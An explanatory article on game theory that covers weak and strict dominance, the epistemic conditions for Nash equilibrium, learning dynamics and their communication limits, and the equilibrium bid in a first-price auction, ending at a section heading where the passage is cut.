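# Weakly dominant strategies and what players must know to play a Nash equilibrium

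## Best responses, dominance and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as her own. It took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists now apply it to auctions, competition between firms, voting and much else. In most games a player's best choice depends on what the others will choose, so she has to know or predict their choices. In some games she does not need to, because she has a strategy that is at least as good as any of her alternatives, whatever the other players do.

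Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right, each without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If Bob plays Left, Ann does better with Up (2 against 1). If he plays Right, she does better with Down (1 against 0). So she needs a belief about what Bob will do, but she doesn't have to be certain. If she thinks he will play Left with probability *p*, Up gives her 2*p* on average and Down gives her 1. She should play Up when *p* is above one half and Down when it is below.

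Now raise Ann's payoff from Up against Right from 0 to 1, and leave everything else alone.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

Up now gives Ann a higher payoff than Down against Left and the same payoff against Right. Her expected payoff from Up is 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, which is never less than the 1 she gets from Down, so she can play Up without predicting what Bob will do. Bob's payoffs have not changed. He still wants Left if Ann plays Up and Right if she plays Down, so he has to predict her choice.

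### The definitions

A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game. Ann's strategy is just a row, but a strategy can include conditions. *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) gives the example of an instruction to buy 100 shares if a stock falls below $10 and none otherwise, which counts as a single choice. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome. It need not be money, and it can reflect concern for other people. When there is no uncertainty, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 0, −2 rank three outcomes the same way. When Ann averages over what Bob might do, the gaps between the numbers matter too.

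A player's conjecture consists of the probabilities she assigns to the others' choices. A best response is a strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff under that conjecture. In the other definitions, *u*(*s*, *t*) is a player's payoff when she plays *s* and the others play the combination *t*.

- A strategy *s* is **strictly dominant** if *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*s′*, *t*) for every alternative *s′* and every *t*.
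- A strategy *s* is **weakly dominant** if *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *t*) for every alternative *s′* and every *t*, and if for each *s′* there is at least one *t* against which *s* is better.
- A **Nash equilibrium** is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

A strictly dominant strategy is therefore also weakly dominant. A strategy is strictly or weakly *dominated* when some single alternative beats it in the corresponding sense.

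Osborne illustrates the two kinds of dominance with a driver at a red light who wants to get away quickly. If the left lane is empty and the right lane holds a car that may turn right and have to wait for a pedestrian, choosing the left lane strictly dominates choosing the right, because it is better whatever that car does. If each lane holds one car and only the one on the right might turn, choosing the left lane weakly dominates, because it is better when that car turns and no different when it goes straight.

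The requirement that *s* be better at least once excludes duplicate strategies. If Up and Down both gave Ann a payoff of 1 in every cell, each would be at least as good as the other against everything Bob could do, but neither would weakly dominate because they never differ. More generally, if two strategies are both at least as good as every alternative against everything, they are at least as good as each other, so their payoffs are equal in every case. A player can therefore have at most one weakly dominant strategy. Much of the literature on auctions and assignment rules uses "dominant" for the looser condition, which omits this requirement. A player with a strategy that is dominant in the looser sense still doesn't need to predict what others will do, but she has no guarantee that the alternatives are ever worse.

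### Dominance gives equilibrium, but not the reverse

A weakly dominant strategy is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players choose. If every player's strategy is weakly dominant, each is therefore a best response to the others, and together they form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses only the "at least as good" half of the definition. Osborne applies the result to a group that must choose a number, such as a tax rate, where each member prefers outcomes closer to her own favorite. Everyone names a number and the group adopts the median. Suppose five people name −2, 0, 0.6, 5 and 10, so the median is 0.6. The member whose true favorite is 5 can't improve the result by naming a different number, because any number above 0.6 leaves the median unchanged and any number below 0.6 lowers it, moving it further from 5. The same reasoning works whatever the others name, so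 naming her true favorite is weakly dominant for each member, and it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to do so.

If the group had used the mean, the result would have been 2.72, and the same member could have moved it to exactly 5 by naming 16.4. To work that out, she would need to know that the other four numbers add up to 8.6. Her preferences are the same under both rules, but she has a reason to find out what the others are naming only under the mean.

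The converse is false, and the second table contains a counterexample. Suppose Ann plays Down and Bob plays Right. Ann gets 1 and would also get 1 from Up, so she cannot gain by switching. Bob gets 2 and would get 0 from Left. Down and Right therefore form a Nash equilibrium, although Up weakly dominates Down. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes a similar case, a game in which both players get 1 if each plays the first of their two strategies and 0 otherwise. Both playing the second is also an equilibrium, since neither can do better by switching alone, and Nash called it "an example of instability".

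It would be too quick to conclude that equilibria of this kind are always bad ones. In another of Osborne's games, B weakly dominates C for both players:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both (B, B) and (C, C) are Nash equilibria, and both players prefer (C, C). But B gives a player the same expected payoff as C if she is certain that the other will play C, and a higher one if she has any doubt.

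Players can use weakly dominated strategies in a Nash equilibrium, as majority voting shows. When an odd number of voters, at least three, choose between two candidates by majority, voting for one's favorite weakly dominates voting for the other. But everyone voting for the candidate most of them like less is also a Nash equilibrium, because no voter can change the result by switching alone.

Unlike a weakly dominated strategy, a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so no Nash equilibrium contains one. If every player has a strictly dominant strategy, those strategies form the only equilibrium.

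### What a player might know

Ann needs to know her own payoffs well enough to compare her rows. She might also know Bob's choice, his payoffs, or whether he is rational. Rational here means only that he plays a best response to his own conjecture.

In the first table, Ann only needs to know what Bob will choose. If she knows that he will play Left, she should play Up, whatever his reasons. His payoffs are useful to her only as evidence about his choice, and only when combined with some belief about his rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker on this point. In this game, even knowing Bob's payoffs and that he is rational is not enough, because a rational Bob plays Left if he expects Up and Right if he expects Down. Ann therefore has to guess what Bob expects her to do, and Bob has to guess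 what she expects him to do. If Left had been strictly dominant for Bob, Ann could have predicted his choice from his payoffs and his rationality alone.

In the second table, Bob similarly cannot be sure that Ann will play Up, even if he knows her payoffs and knows that she is rational. If she is certain that he will play Right, Down is also a best response for her. Bob can rule out Down only if he also believes that Ann gives Left some positive probability. Game theorists call a conjecture cautious when it gives every combination of the others' choices some positive probability.

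Reasoning about other players' guesses requires a distinction between mutual and common knowledge. A fact *E* is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, written *K*(*E*). It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, so that *E*, *K*(*E*), *K*(*K*(*E*)) and every further repetition hold. Suppose an auction house writes privately to each of two bidders that a painting is genuine. Both now know it, but neither knows whether the other received a letter, so the fact is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. If the auctioneer announces it while the bidders can see each other listening, it becomes common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first mathematical analysis to a 1967 report by Friedell and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis in 1969.

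Often players do not know each other's payoffs. Ann then has beliefs about Bob's payoffs, Bob has beliefs about her beliefs, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi dealt with this regress in a three-part paper (1967–68) by assigning each player a *type*. A type represents a player's private information, including whatever shapes her beliefs about the payoffs and the other players' types. In an auction, a bidder's type is often the amount the object is worth to her.

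Whether Ann can know that amount without knowing anything about her rivals depends on the object. If she wants a painting for her own wall, what other people know may not affect how much she would enjoy it. If she is bidding for land that may contain oil, a rival's geological survey affects what the land is worth to her. The painting is a case of *private values*, in which a player's payoff from an outcome does not depend on the others' information. This assumption matters for dominance because it lets Ann work out her own payoffs unaided and check whether one strategy is at least as good as the rest. Without it, she may need to see someone else's survey to know her own payoffs.

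### Being an equilibrium and having a reason to play it

A solution concept is a general rule for picking out strategies or outcomes. Its *informational demand* is what a player must know or believe about the others before she has good reason to follow it. Under private values, weak dominance has no informational demand. Ann's weakly dominant strategy is a best response to every conjecture she could hold, because a strategy that does at least as well as every alternative in each column also does at least as well in any weighted average of the columns.

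Nash equilibrium's demands on players are harder to state, because the definition covers only how the strategies in a list relate to each other. In Nash's words, each player's strategy "is optimal against those of the others". We can check this from the payoffs alone, without knowing what anyone believes. Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their options with set probabilities. But his proof does not explain why a player should expect the others to play their parts in an equilibrium. In the first table, (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are both equilibria. If Ann aims for (Up, Left) while Bob aims for (Down, Right), they play (Up, Right) and each gets nothing.

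Osborne splits the theory of Nash equilibrium into two components: each player chooses rationally given her belief about the others, and every player's belief is correct. He attributes the correct beliefs to experience playing the game. One can imagine a large population for each role, with players drawn at random for every round, so that a player learns how typical opponents behave without getting to know any particular one. An equilibrium is then a steady state, a pattern of play from which no player has a reason to deviate. Osborne also notes that the theory doesn't describe how players reach such a state, or whether doing so takes 10 rounds of experience or 1,000.

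Nash considered this question himself. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, report that his doctoral thesis offered two interpretations of equilibrium, neither of which appears in his other publications. The "mass action" interpretation resembles Osborne's populations. The other asks what a rational prediction of the players' behavior would be. If there is exactly one such prediction and the players know it, it must be an equilibrium, since otherwise someone would gain by departing from it. But it is not clear that a game like the first table has a single rational prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry that has grown among game theorists since the late 1980s. If players choose simultaneously, it is puzzling how they could come to have correct beliefs about one another's choices, unless they learn them from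 history or custom. Assuming that everyone is rational, and that this is common knowledge, does not generally solve the problem.

When people depart from a Nash equilibrium, either they are choosing badly given their beliefs or their beliefs are wrong, and we may not be able to tell which from their choices alone. Wrong beliefs cannot explain a departure from a strictly dominant strategy, provided that the model has the player's payoffs right. They can explain a departure from a weakly dominant strategy, but only if the player is certain that the others will act in a way that gives her choice the same payoff as the dominant one.

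In the second table, (Up, Left) is an equilibrium, but Ann and Bob have different grounds for playing it. Ann can justify Up from her own payoffs. Bob can justify Left only if he thinks Ann is at least twice as likely to play Up as Down, and his own payoffs give him no reason to think so. What would give him a reason depends on the game, as does how often players are in Ann's position rather than Bob's.

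## Coordination and matching pennies: what players must know to be at a Nash equilibrium

Two players can be at a Nash equilibrium by accident, even if neither knows anything about the other. But to rely on equilibrium as a prediction, we would want to know what knowledge guarantees it. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), the game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger looked for the weakest conditions that would do so. The conditions for two players were weaker than many of their colleagues had supposed, but games with three or more players require considerably stronger ones.

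### When each player knows the other's choice

Suppose Ann chooses C or D, Bob chooses c or d, and both want to match.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (C, c) and (D, d) are Nash equilibria, and neither player has a dominant strategy. Ann should play C if she thinks the chance that the other player plays c is above one third, and D if she thinks it is lower.

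Aumann and Brandenburger make the preliminary observation that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Here, knowing something means only giving it probability one. The result holds because each player then plays a best response to the others' choices, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that are best responses to one another.

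As before, Ann can ignore Bob's payoffs and rationality once she knows his choice. She also doesn't need to know whether he knows her choice. Aumann and Brandenburger show this with a table of types, where a type specifies a player's choice and beliefs. Ann's possible types are C1, D1 and D2, and Bob's are c1, d1 and d2, where the letter is the player's choice. Whatever their type, each player assigns probability ½ to each of two of the other player's types.

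| | c1 | d1 | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **D1** | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **D2** | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Suppose Ann's type is D2 and Bob's is d2. Ann thinks Bob is d1 or d2. He plays d either way, so she knows his choice, and D is her best response. Bob thinks Ann is D1 or D2, so he knows she will play D, and d is his best response. They are at the equilibrium (D, d).

But Ann does not know that Bob knows her choice. She thinks there is an even chance that he is type d1, who thinks she is as likely to play C as D. She also doesn't know that he is rational, because d1 plays d even though he expects ½ from it and 1 from c. Bob has the same doubt about Ann's rationality, because her type D1 makes the same mistake.

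They have reached the worse of the two equilibria. The observation applies equally well to both, so it doesn't help predict which one people will play. It also assumes that Ann knows what she usually has to guess, and most of the difficulty with Nash equilibrium lies in finding a substitute for that knowledge.

### When each player knows the other's beliefs

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the pennies match and Bob wins if they differ.

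| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In matching pennies, whatever the two players show, one of them would rather have shown the other side of the coin, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If each player knew the other's choice, at least one of them would be acting irrationally. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player shows heads with probability ½.

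On the traditional reading, each player tosses her coin. But if Bob is equally likely to show either side, Ann wins half the time with heads, tails or any mixture of them, so it is a little hard to see why she would randomize. Aumann and Brandenburger use a newer reading, which they trace to Harsanyi and others, in which each player makes a definite choice and the probability ½ describes the other player's uncertainty about it. A mixed equilibrium is then a pair of conjectures, each of which assigns positive probability only to best responses to the other.

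By Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A, if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures about each other's actions are mutual knowledge in a two-player game, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

To prove it, we take any choice of Ann's to which Bob gives positive probability. Bob knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows that she is rational, so he is certain that she will play a best response to that conjecture. This choice must therefore be a best response, or Bob would be giving positive probability to something he is certain will not happen. The same argument with the names swapped covers Bob's choices.

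Suppose all the theorem's conditions hold and Bob thinks that Ann will show heads with probability 0.6. He wants the pennies to differ, so his only best response is tails. Ann knows his conjecture and his payoffs, and knows that he is rational, so she is certain he will show tails, and her best response is tails. Bob knows her conjecture, so he should be certain that she will show tails, which contradicts the 0.6. The same contradiction arises for every probability except ½.

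The theorem is about what the players believe, and their actual choices can be any that those beliefs allow. Both may show heads, and Bob then loses and wishes he had switched, although he made no mistake given what he knew.

Knowing another person's conjecture seems like a demanding requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what those statistics are. She therefore knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she does. Aumann and Brandenburger admit that the example has weaknesses, and use it only to show that such knowledge is possible when money is at stake.

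Theorem A does not require common knowledge, which was a surprise at the time. Tan and Werlang had proved a similar theorem in 1988 by assuming common knowledge of payoffs, conjectures and rationality, and several textbooks and surveys treated common knowledge of the equilibrium itself as necessary. Aumann had written in 1987 that "the common knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory", a remark he withdrew in the 1995 paper.

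### Whether people know each other's payoffs

In some games, players don't need to know each other's conjectures. If Ann has a strictly dominant strategy, Bob needs to know only her payoffs, which experimenters can tell him, and that she is rational.

In *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017) had 164 people in Heidelberg rank eight ways of paying themselves and a stranger. The participants then played four two-by-two games built from the same payments. Half of them could see how their opponent had ranked the outcomes and half could not. One of the games, in euros, was this:

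| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

If the row player cares only about her own money, U is strictly dominant and the column player, if he is selfish too, should choose L. But some people would rather both got €7 than take €8 and leave the other with €3. For a row player like that, U is not dominant, and (D, R) is also an equilibrium. The column player cannot tell from the payoffs in euros which kind of person he is facing, and he may guess wrong. Brunner and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Paul Healy in which both players correctly predicted the other's ranking of the outcomes in only 64% of games.

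In 147 decisions, a player had no dominant strategy but faced an opponent who had a strictly dominant one. About 29% of these decisions matched the equilibrium when the opponent's ranking was hidden, and about 51% when it was visible. The gap was wider, roughly 24% against 55%, among participants who had never played a strictly dominated strategy.

Knowing the opponent's preferences made a large difference, but nearly half of the informed players still departed from equilibrium. Some of them may have had good reason, since participants who had a strictly dominant strategy ignored it about a quarter of the time, averaged over the four games. In the game above, a column player who wants only money does better with R whenever the chance of D is above one fifth. R was therefore his best response if he expected opponents to ignore a dominant strategy as often as participants did on average. He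 still didn't know whether his opponent was rational, and he was right not to assume it.

Healy's more recent work, *Epistemic Experiments* (2024), also suggests that rationality itself fails. He elicited people's utilities, their beliefs, and their beliefs about others' beliefs, and found irrational choices even in two-by-two games where social preferences did not show up. These choices seemed to come from loss aversion and stubbornness.

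### Why a third player makes it harder

With a third player, Matt, Ann's conjecture covers pairs of choices, one by Bob and one by Matt. Ann and Bob may disagree about what Matt will do, so it is unclear whose belief should count as his mixed strategy. Ann may also think that Bob's and Matt's choices are correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the players' choices are independent.

Aumann and Brandenburger deal with both in Theorem B, which needs two stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. If payoffs and rationality are also mutual knowledge, any two players agree about the third, and the agreed conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

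The main step in the proof uses the common prior to show that the players' choices are independent. Across the situations in which the players hold the conjectures they in fact commonly know, Ann's conjecture is the same whatever she chooses, so under the prior her choice is no evidence about the others' choices. The same is true of Bob and Matt, so the three choices are independent within these situations. Everyone's conjecture comes from this shared distribution, so the conjectures agree. By the reasoning behind Theorem A, every choice with positive weight is then a best response.

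Mutual knowledge of the conjectures is enough with two players but not with three, as an example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows. Ann and Bob play matching pennies while Matt looks on and chooses W or E. His choice does not affect their payoffs. W pays him 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they differ, and E pays him 2 regardless. At the game's only Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob each show heads independently with probability ½, so W would pay Matt 1½ on average and he plays E.

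Now suppose Ann and Bob are in one of three rooms. They both know which one, but Matt does not. In each room, the pennies can match in two ways and differ in two ways. The table gives the common prior probability of each way, in units of 1/52. The label in brackets is Matt's type, which is all he learns.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pennies match** | 9 (W1) | 3 (W2) | 1 (W3) |
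| **Pennies differ** | 9 (E1) | 3 (W1) | 1 (W2) |

Suppose Ann and Bob are in room 2 and both show heads. Each thinks the other is equally likely to show either side, so both are playing rationally. Matt's type is W2, so he thinks that either they are in room 2 and the pennies match, or they are in room 3 and the pennies differ. He gives a match probability ¾, so his expected payoff is ¾ × 3 = 2¼ from W and 2 from E, and he plays W.

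The players do not play the equilibrium, although nearly all the conditions of Theorem B hold. They have a common prior, and their payoffs and rationality are common knowledge. Ann and Bob know that Matt is W1 or W2. Both types think a match has probability ¾, so Ann and Bob know his conjecture. Matt also knows theirs. But he thinks they may be in room 3, where Ann would think he might be W3, a type that is certain of a match. He therefore does not know that she knows his conjecture. Adding more rooms can give any finite number of further layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows", and Matt still plays W.

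If the players have no common prior, even common knowledge of their conjectures does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Matt may believe that the pennies match with probability ¾, while Ann and Bob each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. These beliefs can be common knowledge, and Matt will still choose W.

Aumann and Brandenburger also considered assuming that each player treats the others' choices as independent and that everyone agrees about everyone else. Mutual knowledge is then sufficient for any number of players. But they found the independence assumption dubious. Matt, for example, has the right probabilities for Ann and for Bob taken separately, but has reasonable grounds to think that their choices are correlated. Tsakas (2015), in *Correlated-belief equilibrium*, defines a separate solution concept for players like Matt, whose conjectures about each opponent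 are correct but need not be independent.

### How much of this is necessary

None of these conditions is necessary for equilibrium. In the coordination game, Ann might play C because she thinks the chance of c is 0.4, while Bob plays c on a hunch. They are then at the equilibrium (C, c), although neither knew what the other would do. A weaker converse does hold, because for any Nash equilibrium, Aumann and Brandenburger can construct types and beliefs that satisfy their conditions. The conditions therefore do not rule out any equilibrium.

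Polak (1997), *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge, these conditions also imply common knowledge of rationality. Under Theorem B, once payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge, everyone can check that each conjecture puts weight only on best responses, and everyone knows that everyone can check it. Rationality is therefore common knowledge too, although the theorem does not assume it.

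Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, relaxed the common-knowledge assumptions and replaced the common prior with action-consistency, a weaker requirement that amounts to ruling out bets between the players on events they can verify. Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, went further by imposing conditions on only some pairs of players. An earlier version, *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium*, requires common knowledge of conjectures and mutual knowledge of rationality only within pairs. Under these conditions, the players can be at a Nash equilibrium even if not all of them believe that the others are rational.

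All of these results assume that the players' beliefs fit together, but they explain little about how that happens. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, dropped the assumption of a common prior and asked whether players could arrive at one by reasoning, given that their beliefs will prove correct once they play. He found that mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge of correct beliefs are always consistent in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but can contradict each other in other games. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in their survey *Epistemic Game Theory*, take the epistemic results to suggest that "equilibrium behavior cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". That seems right for Ann and Bob's coordination problem, where the knowledge has to come from outside the game.

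### Agreements, conventions and mediators

The simplest outside source is conversation. If Ann and Bob agree on (C, c) beforehand, and each believes the other will keep to it, neither gains by breaking the agreement. In a version of this that game theorists call the announcement test, all players announce their choices at the same moment. If the choices form a Nash equilibrium, no one would want to reconsider after hearing the others.

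Such a test can work even if players are not perfect optimizers. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) studies players who settle for one of their best few responses, such as the best or the second best. It proves a counterpart of the preliminary observation, in which each player must again know the others' choices but nothing about their preferences or how they decide.

A convention can coordinate people's actions without any discussion. Drivers in a country that keeps to the right expect each other to keep right, and keeping right is a best response to that expectation. In other group tasks, the participants must also know what the others know. One example is the binary consensus problem, in which several agents have to settle on the same one of two values. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, prove that the agents can solve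 it only if their strategies are common knowledge.

A mediator can also tell each player what to do, and in some games can achieve things that no Nash equilibrium can. Suppose Ann and Bob each yield or insist in a dispute:

| | yield | insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Insist** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks one of the three cells other than (insist, insist), each with probability one third, and privately tells each player their own part. If Ann hears "insist", she knows that Bob has heard "yield", and insisting gives her 7 instead of 6. If she hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding then gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and insisting gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3½. So she follows the advice either way, and so does Bob. Each gets 5 on average, compared with 4⅔ in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize.

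This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a probability distribution over combinations of choices such that no player, on learning her own part, wants to do something else. Ann has to know how the mediator draws the advice and expect Bob to follow his. She must not know what he was told, because if she knew that both of them had been told to yield, she would insist.

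Aumann later showed that players can reach the same kind of distribution without a mediator. If they have a common prior and are rational in every situation that the prior allows, the prior's distribution over their choices is a correlated equilibrium. The version of his result in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) shows that Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the choices are also independent under that distribution. Matt's three rooms are an example of a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, since everyone in them is rational and shares a prior, but their choices are correlated.

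### Learning by playing

Players can also learn from experience. Dekel and Siniscalchi think learning may justify Nash equilibrium better than reasoning about beliefs does, and Osborne's account of equilibrium as a steady state relies on learning. A player in a repeated game can watch what the others do but usually can't see their payoffs, so it matters whether she can find an equilibrium without knowing those payoffs.

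The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a rule for adjusting one's strategy *uncoupled* if it may depend on one's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the others' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) considers players who have no memory and do not experiment at random. Each player's mixed strategy changes smoothly in continuous time, at a rate that depends only on the current strategies and her own payoffs. The paper proves that no such rule succeeds in every game with exactly one Nash equilibrium, where success means that play comes to rest at the equilibrium and any small displacement from it dies away exponentially.

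Matching pennies shows why this is impossible. Let *p* be Ann's probability of heads and *q* be Bob's, with

d*p*/d*t* = *F*(*p*, *q*) and d*q*/d*t* = *G*(*p*, *q*),

where *F* may depend on Ann's payoffs and *G* on Bob's. Ann is indifferent between heads and tails when *q* = ½. Now raise Bob's payoff for showing heads against tails from 1 to 7/3. He becomes indifferent when *p* = 0.7, so the new game's only equilibrium is (0.7, ½). The rule must rest there, which means that *F*(0.7, ½) = 0. But *F* doesn't depend on Bob's payoffs, so *F*(0.7, ½) = 0 in the original game as well. We can repeat this for any value of *p* strictly between 0 and 1, so *F* is zero all along the line *q* = ½. If Ann drifts away from ½ while Bob stays put, nothing pulls her back. The same goes for Bob.

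Close to the equilibrium, the rule is therefore approximately

d*p*/d*t* = *b*(*q* − ½) and d*q*/d*t* = *c*(*p* − ½)

for some constants *b* and *c*. If *b* and *c* have opposite signs, the players circle the equilibrium. If they have the same sign, there is a direction in which the players move away from it, and if either is zero, some displacements never shrink. In no case do all small displacements die away. To correct her own drift, Ann would need to know where Bob's point of indifference lies, and that depends on his payoffs.

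The conditions matter because players can do better with memory and some randomness. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell describe a rule that uses only the last two rounds. If no player changed her choice between those rounds, and a player's own choice was a best response to the others', she repeats it. Otherwise she picks one of her options at random. Once the players play the same pure equilibrium (one in which each makes a definite choice) two rounds in a row, they stay there, and in any game that has such an equilibrium they eventually will. One round of memory is not enough to guarantee this. In the coordination game with C and D, players using the two-round rule take ten rounds on average to settle, and they are as likely to settle on the worse equilibrium as on the better one.

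Matching pennies has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush report that only about 63% of games have one. For other games, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed *regret testing* in 2006. A player keeps to one mixed strategy for a long stretch while occasionally trying something else. If the alternatives do noticeably better, she draws a new mixed strategy at random. She doesn't have to observe her opponent's actions, or even know that she has an opponent. With regret testing, play in any finite two-player game is close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, though it never settles permanently.

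Under these rules, players find equilibria by nearly blind search, which becomes very slow in larger games. Suppose ten players have two options each and the game has only one equilibrium in which no player randomizes. When they all choose at random, they hit it about once in 1,024 rounds. Under the two-round rule they have to hit it twice in a row, which takes roughly a million rounds.

A cleverer rule could not avoid the problem entirely. *How Long to Equilibrium?* (Hart and Yishay Mansour, 2010) counts how many bits players must exchange to find an equilibrium when each starts out knowing only her own payoffs. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the number of players, whether they are looking for a pure equilibrium or an exact mixed one. The same limit applies when players learn by watching each other play instead of talking, because a player with two options can convey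 at most one bit per round through her choice.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't help much. *Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein, 2017) showed that with many players and two options each, the number of bits they must exchange is still exponential in the number of players, even if a small fraction of them may be far from a best response and the rest need only be close to one. For two players with *N* options each, the paper showed that the communication must grow at least as fast as some power of *N*. Mika Göös and Rubinstein raised the power to nearly 2 the following year. A player's payoff table has *N*² entries, so in the worst games the two can do little better than have one send the other her whole table.

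Correlated equilibrium is much easier to reach. Hart and Mansour showed that the communication it needs grows only polynomially with the number of players. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell had already found a simple uncoupled rule under which the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria over time. Each player looks back at the rounds in which she made her current choice, works out how much more an alternative would have earned her in them, and switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference.

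When every player has a weakly dominant strategy, they need not exchange any bits, because each can find her part of a Nash equilibrium from her own payoffs.

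## The first-price auction: bidding on a prediction of rivals

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Sellers use this format for timber and online advertising, and highway departments award contracts with a version in which the lowest bid wins.

Suppose a painting is worth 0.8 to Ann, in thousands of dollars. If she bids 0.8, she gains nothing, because she either loses or pays what the painting is worth to her. Bidding 0.4 is never worse and sometimes wins at a profit, so it weakly dominates bidding 0.8. Ann can work this out without predicting her rivals' bids, but it doesn't tell her how far below 0.8 to bid. If the highest rival bid is 0.3, she would like to bid just above 0.3, and if it is 0.5, just above 0.5. No single bid is best in both cases, so she has no dominant strategy.

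Ann also doesn't know what the painting is worth to Bob, so even if she knows how his bid depends on his value, she has to average over the values he might have. A strategy here is a plan that assigns a bid to every value the bidder could have. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, whatever a bidder's value, the bid her plan assigns is a best response to the others' plans, on average over their possible values.

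### Deriving the equilibrium bid

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) found such an equilibrium for the Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer lowers the price until someone accepts it. Each bidder only chooses the price she will accept, so the game is the same as a first-price sealed-bid auction. Vickrey compared it to a parlor game in which each player draws a card with her value on it from a deck whose composition everyone knows, and looks only at her own card.

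Assume there are *n* bidders, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that a value is below *x* is *x*. All of them are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average profit. Suppose they all use the same plan β, which gives higher bids for higher values. Ann, whose value is *v*, can copy the bid of someone with value *z*. She then wins if all *n* − 1 rivals have values below *z*, and her expected profit is

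(*v* − β(*z*)) *z*ⁿ⁻¹.

If β is an equilibrium plan, she cannot do better than to choose *z* = *v*. Setting the derivative with respect to *z* to zero at that point gives

(*n* − 1)*v*ⁿ⁻² (*v* − β(*v*)) = β′(*v*) *v*ⁿ⁻¹.

The left side is her gain from winning slightly more often, and the right side is her loss from paying slightly more when she wins. Rearranging, the derivative of β(*v*)*v*ⁿ⁻¹ is (*n* − 1)*v*ⁿ⁻¹. Integrating from zero and dividing by *v*ⁿ⁻¹ gives

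β(*v*) = *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

With this plan, the derivative of Ann's expected profit is (*n* − 1)*z*ⁿ⁻²(*v* − *z*), which is positive when *z* is below *v* and negative when it is above, so *z* = *v* is her best choice. With two bidders, each bids half of their value, and with four, each bids three quarters of it. Vickrey showed that no other equilibrium exists in this case.

The formula also equals the average of the highest rival value, given that all the rivals' values are below *v*. The winner therefore pays the second-highest value on average. She would pay the same on average in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's value is weakly dominant. The seller therefore earns the same average revenue from both auctions, a result economists call revenue equivalence.

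### A bidder with a value of 0.8

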